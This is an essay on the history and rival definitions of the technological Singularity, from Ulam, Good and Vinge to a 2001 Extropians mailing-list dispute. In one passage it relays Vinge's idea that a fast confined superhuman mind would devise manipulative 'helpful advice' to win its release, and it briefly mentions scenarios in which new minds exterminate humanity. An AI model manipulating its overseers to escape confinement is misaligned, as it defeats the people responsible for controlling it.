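# Defining the technological Singularity: the first greater-than-human intelligence, or what follows from it?

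## What "Singularity" meant before the 2001 dispute

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which technology would end human life in its familiar form. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea in the second half of the twentieth century, and most versions involve minds more intelligent than any human. People who use the word have never quite agreed on its meaning. Some mean the arrival of the first such mind, while others mean what they expect to follow, which might be runaway technological progress, a future nobody can forecast, or a completely changed world.

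The difference between the two definitions often hardly matters, since people who expect greater-than-human intelligence usually also expect what is said to follow from it. Two writers disagreed openly about the definition on an internet mailing list in July 2001. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young AI theorist, wrote that the Singularity occurs as soon as any greater-than-human intelligence exists, and Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, rejected that definition. Both men took the word from a small body of earlier writing, and their exchange is hard to follow without knowing that work.

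### Von Neumann's remark and Good's machine

The earliest known use of "singularity" for a point in human history comes from Stanislaw Ulam's recollection of a conversation with his friend John von Neumann, the mathematician and computing pioneer. In the memoir *John von Neumann* (1958), published the year after von Neumann died, Ulam recalled discussing how technology and ways of living were changing ever faster. The change seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before.

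Ulam reports nothing more of the conversation. He does not date it or make clear whether the phrase was von Neumann's or his own. The sentence does not mention intelligent machines. It comes in a page about von Neumann's talk, between a worry that humanity might one day lose its curiosity about science and a paragraph on von Neumann's sense of humour.

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving well. The function 1/x, for example, has no value at x = 0 and grows without limit as x shrinks towards it. An *essential* singularity is more erratic. The function e^(1/z), where z is a complex number, has one at z = 0, and in any region around that point, however small, it comes as close as one likes to every possible value. Ulam and von Neumann may not have meant anything so exact. But on the next page Ulam describes how von Neumann used his knowledge of ancient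 history to forecast events, and calls this "a sort of analytic continuation", the mathematician's method of extending a function beyond the region where it is known. No such extension can reach an essential singularity. So the mathematics behind the word already contained both ideas that later writers attached to it, growth without limit and the failure of forecasting.

The part of the idea about intelligent machines came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) is mostly about a theory of how the brain works, and he expected the first such machine to use vast artificial neural circuits. In its best-remembered passage, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing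 machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could do the same again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. People would never have to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided it was "docile enough" to explain to its makers how to control it.

Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine before 2000. Later writers often credit him with the idea of the Singularity, though the passage does not contain the word. He also starts from a more capable machine than Yudkowsky does. Good's machine far surpasses the cleverest person at everything, so people would now call it a superintelligence, while a greater-than-human intelligence can be ahead by any margin.

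### Vinge puts the two together

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, connected the word "singularity" with intelligent machines. The *Singularity* entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes an interview in which he recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In January 1983 the magazine *Omni* published his piece of about 900 words, which he calls "my first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*.

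The *Omni* piece starts from a flat prediction that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own. When that happens, Vinge wrote, history will have reached "a kind of singularity", and the world will pass beyond human understanding. He compared this to the centre of a black hole, which nobody can see into. The prediction mattered to his work as a novelist, because no novelist can honestly imagine an interstellar future if beings cleverer than the novelist take over first. Vinge's remedy for stories set more than a century ahead was to put a nuclear war in between, so that the world stayed simple enough to describe.

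Ten years later he gave the idea its standard form. On 30 and 31 March 1993 NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute held a symposium in Westlake, Ohio, on speculative, far-off technology. NASA's proceedings, *Vision-21* (1993), list Vinge among the invited keynote speakers, along with the roboticist Hans Moravec. The talk became an essay, Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which predicts that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era will end shortly afterwards. More precisely, Vinge would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four ways in which it might:

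- Computers may "wake up" with more than human intelligence. If a machine can equal a human mind at all, Vinge had little doubt that people could build a better one soon after.
- A large computer network may wake up, together with its users, as a single superhuman entity.
- The interface between a person and a computer may become so close that one could reasonably call the user superhumanly intelligent.
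- Biology may find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

The first three routes depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his dates on its steady improvement over the preceding decades. He grouped the network and interface routes under the name intelligence amplification (IA), meaning the use of technology to raise human intelligence. He thought IA was probably easier than building an artificial mind, since the hardest development problems have already been solved in human beings. He remarked that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. The projects he wanted included chess tournaments open to teams of people and computers, and software that would let a group of colleagues work as one organism. He thought the internet might lead to the Singularity before anything else did.

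Vinge uses an analogy from evolution to explain why a cleverer mind would matter so much. Most animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them, because each trial has to happen in the world. Humans can run trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such trials at far higher speed would be as far ahead of humans as humans are of other animals, and it could work on making still better minds, each sooner than the last.

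Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind when discussing whether people could keep such a mind safely confined. *Weak superhumanity* describes a human-like mind that runs faster. At a million times human speed, it would live through a year in about half a minute. Vinge compared its confinement to being locked in your house by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over years of your own time, you would surely think of some "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. *Strong superhumanity* is a difference in quality, which Vinge admitted he could not describe precisely. He illustrated it by asking whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would reach a single human insight in a thousand years of dog life. Presumably it would not, though Vinge added that the result might be different if the dog's mind were cleverly rewired first. He noticed that most speculation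 assumed the weak kind, and thought the strong kind was the better guide to what would follow.

Vinge's essay is less clear than its reputation suggests about whether the Singularity is the first greater-than-human intelligence or what follows from it. When he gives his dates, "this event" is clearly the creation of that intelligence. He then predicts an exponential runaway that throws out all the old rules, and says it is fair to call "this event" a singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Here "this event" could mean either the new mind or the upheaval. He quotes Ulam's sentence and objects that von Neumann seems to have had only ordinary progress in mind, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he says, there would be a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed. Yet two pages later in the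 NASA printing, he imagines a future in which hardware stalls and no machine ever wakes up, and writes that it lacks "the intellectual runaway which is the essence of the Singularity". A reader could therefore reasonably take either superhuman intelligence or the runaway to be what Vinge meant by the term.

### The Extropians and their lists

Some writers used "Singularity" to mean neither the first greater-than-human intelligence nor what follows from it. In a 1989 passage quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, the novelist Marc Stiegler described it as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms people. In *What is the Singularity?*, published in February 2001, John Smart wrote of technological change becoming effectively instantaneous from the standpoint of present-day humans. He expressly rejected the further proposal that whatever came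 next must be incomprehensible to them.

The Extropians argued about this most. They were a school of transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the biological limits of human life, including ageing and death. They took their name from "extropy", a word coined as the opposite of entropy. Max More and Tom Morrow launched the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992, and the institute's email list became the movement's main meeting place. In late 1998 Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist and a regular on the list, recalled Vinge's definition as the point where intelligence amplification of any kind accelerates development to extreme levels. By his account, the definition did not require an artificial mind, and he preferred to think of the Singularity as a process rather than "some mythical rapture".

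That same year the economist Robin Hanson tried to clarify the idea. Hanson (1998) explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that people had held thousands of conversations about it, but these were too unfocused to test anything. He invited 34 people, including Good, Yudkowsky and Sandberg, to write comments. Thirteen did, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who separated the idea into three claims. Vinge replied to the comments, and anyone could join a debate on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September.

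SL4 was a more specialised list that Yudkowsky had started. The name stands for "Shock Level 4", the top of a scale he had devised for how strange a future a person can contemplate calmly, and the Singularity belonged to that level. Some people wrote on both lists. In January 2002, Dan Clemmensen mentioned that he had lost his early essay, *Paths to the Singularity* (1996), and the Australian writer Damien Broderick, another Extropians regular, posted his copy to SL4 the same day.

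Yudkowsky signed his 2001 messages as Research Fellow of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He had founded the institute the year before with backing from Brian and Sabine Atkins. At the time, it aimed to bring about the Singularity by building an AI that could improve itself and would remain friendly to humans.

### The exchange of July 2001

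The dispute was between two kinds of definition. Under the *threshold definition*, the Singularity occurs when the first greater-than-human intelligence comes into existence, regardless of what it does afterward.

Under an *outcome definition*, the Singularity is a change in the world, such as runaway progress, the failure of prediction or a global transformation. Any cause would qualify, but a new kind of mind that changed nothing would not count as the Singularity.

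The messages below all went to the Extropians list, and the times are those of its archive, in Mountain Daylight Time.

- 28 July, 21:19: Lee Corbin writes in a thread called "Big Bang is Bunk".
- 28 July, 21:52: Yudkowsky answers him.
- 29 July, 10:27: Stirling Westrup replies to Yudkowsky.
- 30 July, 08:44: Goertzel joins in, under the subject line "Singularity vs. Ronald Mcdonald".
- 30 July, 09:11: Harvey Newstrom starts a new thread, "What is the singularity?", to which all the later messages belong.
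- 30 July, 10:38: E. Shaun Russell, Operations Officer of the Extropy Institute, replies to Newstrom.
- 30 July, 10:55: Yudkowsky reposts a letter of his from the March 2000 issue of the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*.
- 30 July, 11:37: Sandberg replies to Newstrom.
- 30 July, 19:16: J. R. Molloy replies to Michael Butler, who has by now posted a working definition of his own.
- 30 July, 20:33: Corbin responds to Butler's definition.
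- 30 July, 20:46: Broderick answers Corbin with an extract from his book *The Spike*.
- 30 July, 21:51: Brent Allsop replies to Butler.
- 31 July, 00:52: Corbin writes back to Broderick.
- 31 July, 02:30: Butler replies to Molloy.
- 31 July, 22:34: John Grigg responds to Broderick's extract.

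## The threshold view: the first greater-than-human intelligence is the Singularity

Yudkowsky stated his definition to correct Corbin's version of it. By 27 July 2001, the "Big Bang is Bunk" thread had turned to how long people might live and how fast they might think. Yudkowsky wrote there that day that, at a hundred million times human speed, a billion years of experience would take about five minutes (the correct figure is ten years). The next evening Corbin wrote that, as he understood it, the Singularity Institute defined the Singularity as infinite processing in a finite time, "by imploding to basement universes" if necessary. A basement universe is a hypothetical pocket of space that has split off from our own. Corbin called this the "big S" Singularity and doubted that anyone knew whether it would happen. He thought a "little-s" singularity like Vinge's was more likely. In that version,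 billions of minds within a few light seconds of each other would trade so much information that all earlier history would seem out of date.

Corbin had some grounds for his version. In a letter published in March 2000, Yudkowsky recalled that he and others had "half-seriously" speculated about progress going to infinity. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years while humans do the research. If AIs running on those computers then take over, the researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

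Yudkowsky replied to Corbin that infinite processing in a finite time was not part of the definition. He wrote that physics had not settled whether such processing was possible, and that the institute's goals did not depend on it. In his definition, the Singularity occurs "as soon as any greater-than-human intelligence comes into existence", whether "big or small". His only other condition was that the intelligence be "genuine, hardware transhumanity", and not "just humans put together in interesting shapes".

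### Clause by clause

"Any" means that the route does not matter. The Singularity Institute's introductory page on the Singularity, which a blogger reposted in 2010, lists artificial intelligence, direct links between brains and computers, biological augmentation, genetic engineering, and scanning a brain finely enough to run a copy of it on a computer. Some list members missed this. Spike Jones, whom Newstrom quoted on 30 July, took Yudkowsky to mean the point when *machine* intelligence exceeds human intelligence, and so did Molloy. Butler told Molloy that a superintelligence need not be an AI, and that he believed Yudkowsky would agree.

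Butler was right. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) had estimated when each technology would arrive if nobody intervened and none of the others came first. He put adults with brains altered for greater rationality at 2015, AI and brain–computer headbands at 2020, and uploading, which means copying a person's mind into a computer, at 2040. He favoured AI because he thought extra effort could speed it up most easily, but the other routes would also have counted as the Singularity.

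"Big or small" probably refers to Corbin's capital and small "s". At face value, it means that the size of the lead does not matter, so a mind only slightly cleverer than the cleverest human would qualify. The institute was stricter on its introductory page, where a single mind would be a Singularity if it were "significantly beyond the humanly possible level".

Yudkowsky had already given his reason for the hardware condition in *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000, revised April 2001), a statement of what he and his allies stood for. He wanted the Singularity to be a natural event that people bring about with technology, rather than a religious or mystical one, and his test was whether anyone presses a button. Building an AI or rewiring a brain passes the test, but a new personal philosophy doesn't, even if it makes people much cleverer. He thought that without such a rule, "the meme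 will disintegrate".

"Hardware" is still an awkward word for this, since the route Yudkowsky favoured was a program that improves its own code. He seems to have meant a change in a mind's machinery, including its program, rather than in its opinions. "Transhumanity" was no clearer. On 9 August, twelve days after using the word in his definition, he told the list that how to define it was still an open issue.

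The clause about "interesting shapes" excludes companies, committees and research teams, no matter how much more they can do than any one member. Westrup objected to that exclusion the next day.

"But that's it" matters most, because it excludes everything that happens afterwards from the definition. Yudkowsky expected a great deal to follow, including the enormous speed-up he had described on 27 July, but none of it had to happen for the Singularity to have occurred.

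### The case for the threshold

Corbin's version shows the problem with putting a forecast into the definition. If physics turned out to forbid infinite processing, there would be no Singularity under that definition, even if machines far cleverer than people ran the world. Yudkowsky avoided this problem by defining the Singularity by its cause. An observer would have to find out whether a greater-than-human mind existed, which may be hard, but would not have to wait to see what it did.

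The institute's introductory page also gave a reason to define the Singularity by smarter minds, rather than by the first mind that thinks faster than people or the first that improves itself. It agreed that the differences in speed could be huge, since most neurons fire at most 200 times a second, while the chips of the time ran at two billion cycles. But it thought better thinking mattered more than faster thinking, and used chimpanzees as its example. A human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and by the institute's figure the two species share 98.4% of their DNA. The other 1.6% of 3 billion base pairs is 48 million base pairs, or 12 million bytes at two bits each. This modest difference made all of human technology possible, without a thousandfold gain in speed or an ape that could rewrite its own brain. One more improvement of that kind could therefore matter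 just as much, even if no other followed.

That is a good argument for caring about quality of mind, but a weaker one for "big or small", because the gap between chimpanzees and humans is not small.

Yudkowsky also had a practical reason for his choice, since he wanted to make the Singularity happen. In the *Principles* he redefined the word "Singularitarian", which had meant someone who advocates the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity. He used it for someone who thinks that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and who works to that end. He graded this commitment, giving 25% for helping when an opportunity arises, 50% for looking for opportunities, and 80% for full-scale planning. His definition suited this goal because people can set out to build a mind. It is hard to see how anyone could set out to build a failure of forecasting. By 2004 the institute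 was describing itself as "devoted solely to creating the Singularity", in a passage copied into the blog post *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004). *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* (Yudkowsky 2002) complained that the inventor Ray Kurzweil only wanted to predict it.

In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky set out how an activist should choose between actions. For each action, the activist multiplies the probability of each possible future by how good or bad that future would be, then adds the results to get the action's value. In his example, one action gives a 50% chance of the Singularity and a 30% chance of "nanowar", a war fought with molecular-scale weapons. A more cautious action gives 45% and 20%. If nothing else is at stake, the cautious action is better when nanowar would be more than half as bad as the Singularity would be good, because it lowers the chance of the Singularity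 by five percentage points and the chance of nanowar by ten.

This arithmetic needs a Singularity that either happens or doesn't and that is worth having, but the threshold definition guarantees only the first. A mind slightly cleverer than any human, kept in a locked laboratory, would meet the definition without preventing any wars. Yudkowsky seems to have noticed this, because in the *Plan* he called the creation of greater-than-human intelligence the "old definition" and stated the Singularitarians' goal separately. They wanted a transhuman powerful enough to avert disaster and decide what should happen next, so crossing the threshold was a means to that outcome.

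The threshold view does better at letting people disagree about what the Singularity will bring. In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky listed some things a Singularitarian might expect: economic growth that ends poverty, a planet turned into tiny computers with everyone uploaded into a private paradise, or a future there is no point in predicting. He thought people with these different expectations should all divide their efforts in about the same way. This is too strong as a general rule, since anyone who expects the new minds to exterminate humanity has an excellent reason to work against them. Yudkowsky considered that case, which he called a "Shiva-Singularity", and argued that all of humanity might still share it as a goal, because dying in the creation of something better is less pointless than dying of old age. I doubt that many people would agree. But the optimist and the person who expects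 extermination are at least arguing about the same event, which they would not be if each had defined the Singularity by what they expected from it.

He applied the definition even where it gave an unattractive result. He wrote that someone who plans to be the first person uploaded, and to leave everyone else behind, is not a Singularitarian. Under the definition, the event she is working towards would still qualify as the Singularity.

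### How the wording moved

Yudkowsky did not always keep to the threshold definition, even within one document. He wrote in the *Principles* that the Singularity "is simply the creation of greater-than-human intelligence". But in the preface he took the usual meaning to be a drastic global change that such an intelligence brings about, which is an outcome definition.

Yudkowsky's earlier definitions included more than greater-than-human intelligence. In a September 1998 debate, Hanson wanted to discuss only Vinge's concept because he feared that the general idea was coming to mean whatever people wanted it to mean. Yudkowsky objected that the Singularity was "a real event that happens to a civilization", which Vinge had noticed rather than invented. His conception then had four parts: unknowability, greater-than-human intelligence, changes in the basic rules, and positive feedback, in which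 smarter minds make still smarter ones. His July 2001 definition kept only greater-than-human intelligence.

In the same year, Yudkowsky also set a minimum level of intelligence for the Singularity. Max More had doubted that human-level AI would lead straight to something drastically more intelligent. *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) answered by describing an AI that works on its own code. Each gain in intelligence lets it make the code more efficient, which makes it more intelligent again. Whether this continues depends on how large each gain is compared with the one before. If each is half the size of the last, all the later gains together only equal the first (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1), and the process stalls. If each is at least as large as the last, the process keeps going. To count it as a Singularity, Yudkowsky required the process to reach a level unimaginably far above human intelligence,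 and called anything less an "Inflexion Point, not a Singularity Point".

He admitted that an AI might stop improving a little above the human level, though he thought it unlikely. Such a machine would amount to a Singularity by his July 2001 standard but not by his 1998 one.

One could defend Yudkowsky by taking "a real event" seriously and saying that he was improving his description of one thing, not changing the subject. People likewise described lightning in many different ways before anyone knew that it was electrical. But they could point at lightning, while in 1998 a description was all anyone had to identify a Singularity. In a case like the stalled AI, where only parts of the description fit, someone has to decide which parts count.

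### Is the failure of prediction part of the definition?

Two days after he wrote "but that's it", Yudkowsky reposted his letter of March 2000 to the list. The letter says that the word "Singularity" really refers to the arrival of minds more intelligent than ours, "and the breakdown of our predictions as a result". On 20 March 2002 he told the list that the Singularity is the point when technology improves on human intelligence, "and the subsequent breakdown of our current models". He called this Vinge's original definition.

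If the breakdown in prediction is part of the definition, a greater-than-human mind counts as a Singularity only if people fail to foresee what follows, and nobody can check that on the day the mind arrives. It is also unclear how much foresight has to fail. Yudkowsky illustrated the strong version of the claim with the chess computer Deep Blue in *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), an essay for the institute's blog. He argued that you would have to play at Deep Blue's level to know where it would move. That is true, but a weak player could still predict with great confidence that Deep Blue would win.

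This reading is especially uncomfortable for the institute, which might have had to conclude that it had not created the Singularity if everything had gone as planned. The plan depended on at least one prediction holding true: that its AI would stay friendly after becoming more intelligent than its makers.

Alternatively, the breakdown in prediction is an effect of the Singularity, not part of its definition. The words "as a result" and "subsequent" support this reading, since an event's results are normally distinct from the event. The threshold definition then holds whether or not the claim about prediction is true.

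The name "Singularity" fits less well on this reading. The institute kept Vinge's comparison with a black hole, but the comparison would not hold if people could still forecast what happens after greater-than-human intelligence arrives. I don't think this matters much, since physicists kept the word "atom", from the Greek for "uncuttable", after they learned to split atoms.

The more important problem is that the bare definition gives no reason to care about the event. The institute called the first smarter mind the key moment "because it's this that makes the future genuinely unlike the past", which is a claim about effects. Its introductory page also shows how easy it is to confuse the two readings. The institute began the page by defining the Singularity as the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. Further down, it described the failure of extrapolation as something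 that "the basic definition of the Singularity points out", although that definition does not mention forecasting.

Yudkowsky went further in his June 2002 message about Kurzweil, writing that what he and Vinge called the Singularity "are the events that grow out of transhuman intelligence". Taken literally, this is an outcome definition, and it came less than a year after the threshold one.

Yudkowsky eventually separated the claims in the 2007 essay. He treated unpredictability, which he credited to Vinge, and runaway feedback, which he credited to Good and himself, as distinct theses about what happens once technology improves on human intelligence. He complained that many other definitions of the Singularity lacked "separate premises and conclusions". In his own scheme, the smarter mind is among the premises, and unpredictability and feedback are conclusions that require argument.

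## The outcome views: the Singularity is what happens to the world

In July 2001, people on the Extropians list defined the Singularity in four ways: a runaway pace of change, the failure of prediction, the transformation of everyone's life, and self-sustaining improvement. These definitions overlap, and some people held more than one, but an observer would look for something different under each.

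### A runaway pace of change

Newstrom started the thread "What is the singularity?" because he suspected that list members had begun to use the word to mean AI, which they thought was the most likely cause of the Singularity. He remembered a more general meaning, but he was not sure of his memory and asked whether anyone shared it. He wrote that any exponential curve "soon becomes almost vertical" and that nobody can predict what lies beyond the point where the rate of growth is infinite. Self-modifying AI might produce such growth, but so might runaway nanotechnology (machines built at the scale of molecules), the collapse of the universe or "the advent of a true religion".

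Butler's working definition, which Corbin quoted in his reply, was that a singularity occurs when "everything seems to be happening at once" and the rate of change becomes too great to calculate. This definition did not involve infinity. Six months earlier, Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, had described technological change so fast and so deep that it amounts to "a rupture in the fabric of human history". Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, defined the Singularity as a future period in which the pace of change transforms human life irreversibly. In both works he added that growth rates would stay finite and only look infinite to people with today's minds.

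These definitions are attractive because they require no theory of intelligence. Economists already measure output, and engineers already measure how much computing a dollar buys, so nobody has to decide whether a machine is smarter than a person. The definitions also allow for a Singularity that results from several technologies together.

### Which kinds of growth reach a wall

Newstrom's wall rests on a mathematical mistake. Growth is exponential when the rate of increase is proportional to the amount already there. If x is the amount and k is a constant, then

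dx/dt = kx, which gives x = x₀e^(kt),

where x₀ is the starting amount and t is the time since the start. The doubling time never changes. If it is two years, x is about a million times larger after 40 years and about a million billion times larger after a century. Those are huge numbers, but they are finite, and so is the value at every later date.

The curve also doesn't turn vertical at any particular moment. A simple exponential has no bend at a fixed date, because every stretch of it has the same shape. On a graph it seems to shoot up near the right-hand edge, but if you extend the graph by fifty years and rescale it, the apparent bend moves fifty years to the right. Kurzweil calls this bend the "knee of the curve", and in 2005 he thought technology was beginning to reach it.

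To become infinite at a finite date, growth has to accelerate more than that. In hyperbolic growth the rate of increase is proportional to the square of the amount:

dx/dt = kx², which gives x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t).

The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(kx₀), where x becomes infinite. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. In Yudkowsky's half-serious speculation, the first doubling takes two years, so all of them together take four. The first ten multiply x by about a thousand and leave a day and a half for the infinitely many that follow.

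The square arises because Yudkowsky's AI researchers run on the computers they improve. Their speed is proportional to x, so x enters the equation twice.

Allsop made the correction in Newstrom's thread, addressing it to Butler. He argued that exponential growth will pass any finite level but never reach infinity. To do so, progress would have to be "asymptotic", by which he meant that its slope becomes infinite before some fixed date. He thought this might require something like the physicist Frank Tipler's omega point, a final state of the universe in which everyone becomes all-knowing and all-powerful, and he doubted that it would ever happen.

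Allsop added that even people who lived through such growth would never reach a wall, because their minds would be speeding up too. Yudkowsky's series supports this. If a mind's speed rises in proportion to x, that mind experiences each doubling as two years, however short it is in calendar time. The mind therefore experiences infinitely many years within the four calendar years, and growth is only exponential when measured in experienced years.

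So Newstrom was wrong that any exponential becomes a wall. It is harder to say whether technology's growth is exponential. *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002) includes an earlier correspondence on this between Kurzweil and Moravec. Kurzweil had assumed that computing power is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power. Under these assumptions, computing power grows exponentially. If the computing budget also grows exponentially, the result is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself keeps growing. This curve is far steeper but still finite at every date.

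In February 1999 Moravec objected that independent innovations multiply each other's effects. For example, an algorithm that halves the work and a chip design that doubles the speed together give a fourfold gain. On that assumption, computing power (V) grows exponentially with knowledge (W), and both become infinite at a finite date. The two men agreed that this was too optimistic and that Kurzweil's assumption was too pessimistic. Kurzweil then noticed that if the resources for computing also grow in proportion to knowledge, total computing power is proportional to W² and again becomes infinite at a finite date.

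Moravec thought the boundary lay between W and W² and found that range hard to analyse, but for this family of curves the boundary is W itself. If knowledge grows at a rate proportional to W raised to any fixed power above 1, even 1.01, it becomes infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil concluded that a rather subtle difference in assumptions determines whether knowledge becomes infinite or only grows very fast. He supposed that the real curve would stop just short of infinity.

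The computer scientist Ed Felten wrote in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that he knew of no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity, and that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied in the comments that human population once did. Its annual growth rate rose from 0.001% to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%, so its doubling time fell from about 70,000 years to about 70. But population growth has slowed since the 1960s.

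Christiano also expected growth to slow down eventually. He asked whether the economy could first reach growth of 10% or even 100% a year, and he thought most people would count a very large rise in growth rates as a singularity. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. At 10% it doubles in about seven years, and at 100% it doubles every year. This gives the pace view a usable test, because an observer could use published statistics to check whether growth had reached a given threshold. But someone would first have to choose the threshold, since no feature of the growth curve determines it.

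Russell suggested choosing the point where people can no longer adapt as fast as technology changes, which he wrote they had so far managed to do. That is closer to what people mean when they call change "too fast", but adaptability is much harder to measure than output. In an imaginary conversation in Kurzweil's 2005 book, a woman called Molly, speaking in 2004, asks him how she will know that the Singularity is coming. He tells her that she will have a million emails in her in-box, and she replies that it sounds as if she is just about there.

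### The failure of prediction

A list member who signed himself Zero Powers answered Newstrom from memory. He was fairly sure that Vinge had described a point beyond which "it would be impossible to predict anything", or "something like that". In the 2002 exchange, More listed this idea as the first of three current meanings and called it a "prediction horizon". Vinge had made a weaker claim to Broderick, that prediction beyond superhuman intelligence would be "qualitatively different" from earlier futurism.

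This view suits the word best, since a singularity in physics is a place where the model stops working. It also gives planners information they need. If present trends are no use for predicting the world after 2045, a pension plan that runs to 2070 is guesswork, whatever causes the change and however fast it comes.

Nick Szabo, the computer scientist who coined the term "smart contract", did not see what was new about an unpredictable future. He objected that if unpredictability defines a singularity, the stock market and most of the weather are singularities already. Similarly, few people in the 1440s imagined a society in which most adults could read, and few in the early 1950s foresaw the sexual revolution.

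The best reply is that markets and weather are partly predictable. Forecasters cannot say what a share will cost next Tuesday, but they expect long-run gains and occasional crashes. Climate scientists disagree about future warming, but only by a few degrees. If superhuman minds existed, forecasters would be unsure of even basic facts about the future, such as whether any humans would be left.

That answers the stock market example, but Szabo's historical examples are harder to answer. Printing changed society in ways that nobody foresaw. Still, someone in 1440 could have forecast correctly that a century later most Europeans would be farming and kings would be collecting taxes. Prediction can therefore fail on some questions and succeed on others, so anyone who defines the Singularity by the failure of prediction has to name the questions on which forecasts must fail. An observer could then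 collect forecasts on those questions now, but could check only in hindsight whether they did any better than guesses.

It would also matter who was making the forecasts. As More pointed out, faster progress shortens the number of years people can see ahead, but the horizon also moves outwards as they advance. If it keeps moving, they never cross it. Allsop accepted "singularity" as a name for this receding horizon, but he thought the word misled people into fearing that they would one day be lost. He believed nobody can advance faster than they can understand. This hardly follows, since people often live with technology that only its designers understand.

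Kurzweil told More that someone, possibly a superintelligence, would always understand the latest changes. In *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (2002), Vinge relayed a similar remark by Moravec, that people whose own intellect keeps pace with the improvement see no singularity. So by this definition, an enhanced person and an unenhanced one could disagree about whether the Singularity had happened and both be right.

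Kurzweil settles on the viewpoint of unenhanced humans, but he thinks they can foresee some of what comes after the Singularity. He ended his first book, written in the 1980s, with the arrival of machines more intelligent than people, because he found it difficult to see any further. By 2001, after thinking about it for twenty years, he believed he could make meaningful statements about life after that point. Under a definition that strictly requires prediction to fail, the accuracy of those statements would be evidence that no Singularity had taken place.

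### A transformation of everyone's life

Corbin liked Butler's definition, but he had always supposed that the capital-S Singularity meant "a few moments of truly global transformation on Earth", which would affect everyone's life "whether they realized it or not". He used a small "s" for a weaker version, in which a single entity rapidly transcends its former condition. Two days earlier, he had used the capital letter for infinite processing. He admitted that neither new meaning matched Vinge's very well, and added that "there may be no going back".

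Of the four views, this one comes closest to explaining why people outside the mailing lists might care. A steep curve or a clever machine in a laboratory may mean nothing to a farmer or a nurse, but a change in everybody's life would affect them too. The test is also easy to state. If many people's lives have gone on as before, the Singularity has not happened. Because Corbin allowed for people who don't realise what has happened to them, an investigator would have to examine people's circumstances rather than just ask them.

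A definition that requires change for "everyone" is hard to meet, however. During the 2002 chat the host, magazine editor Gardner Dozois, asked whether the Singularity would reach "dirt farmers in China and Mexico" or leave their lives much as they were. Kurzweil answered that such farmers would soon have mobile phones, because technology that starts out unaffordable ends up almost free. But he had told More a few months earlier that some people still plough with oxen, and that this had not appreciably slowed Intel's progress with microprocessors. That progress could be enough for a Singularity defined by pace, but Corbin's definition would not be met until the change reached the people who plough with oxen.

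The phrase "a few moments" is just as demanding. In the version More preferred, which he called the Singularity as a surge, the transformation still happens, but not suddenly. He expected humans to move, within a historically brief period, to a condition without ageing and with far greater intelligence. People might go through it at different times and in stages, probably with much longer lives first and superintelligence later. He would commit only to a date no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100, and his best guess was around the middle of the century.

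One of More's reasons was the lag between inventing something and using it well. Businesses had used computers for decades before the effect on productivity became clear in the mid-1990s, because firms first had to reorganise their work. He also worried about how the sudden version affected its believers. If the Singularity is an event on a fixed date that other people will bring about, it starts to resemble a "Future Rapture". He already knew of too many advocates of longer life who apparently neglected diet and exercise because they expected medicine to cure ageing in time.

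Corbin's definition is also too broad, because it does not mention technology or intelligence. A large asteroid impact could count as the Singularity, since it would transform everyone's life within hours. So could a full-scale nuclear war, which Vinge had used in his stories to postpone the Singularity.

### Improvement that sustains itself

Westrup answered Yudkowsky's definition with the question "By who's definition?" He would agree that the Singularity had occurred once there was a mind that could improve its own intelligence enough to "bootstrap itself into a Power". A Power, in Vinge's fiction, is a being of godlike intelligence. Westrup then listed five routes, off the top of his head:

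- a self-improving AI that has enough hardware or can design and make more
- a critical number of humans joined into a hive mind, which then redesigns humanity genetically, perhaps by means of viruses
- cyborgs that design new parts and new surgical techniques for themselves
- large numbers of uploaded or simulated brains working together on improving humanity
- microscopic robots that rewire brains, with the rewired brains deciding on the next changes

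In each case, the result of one round of improvement helps to design the next. Yudkowsky's rule against "humans put together in interesting shapes" would exclude the hive mind, but Westrup saw no reason for that rule.

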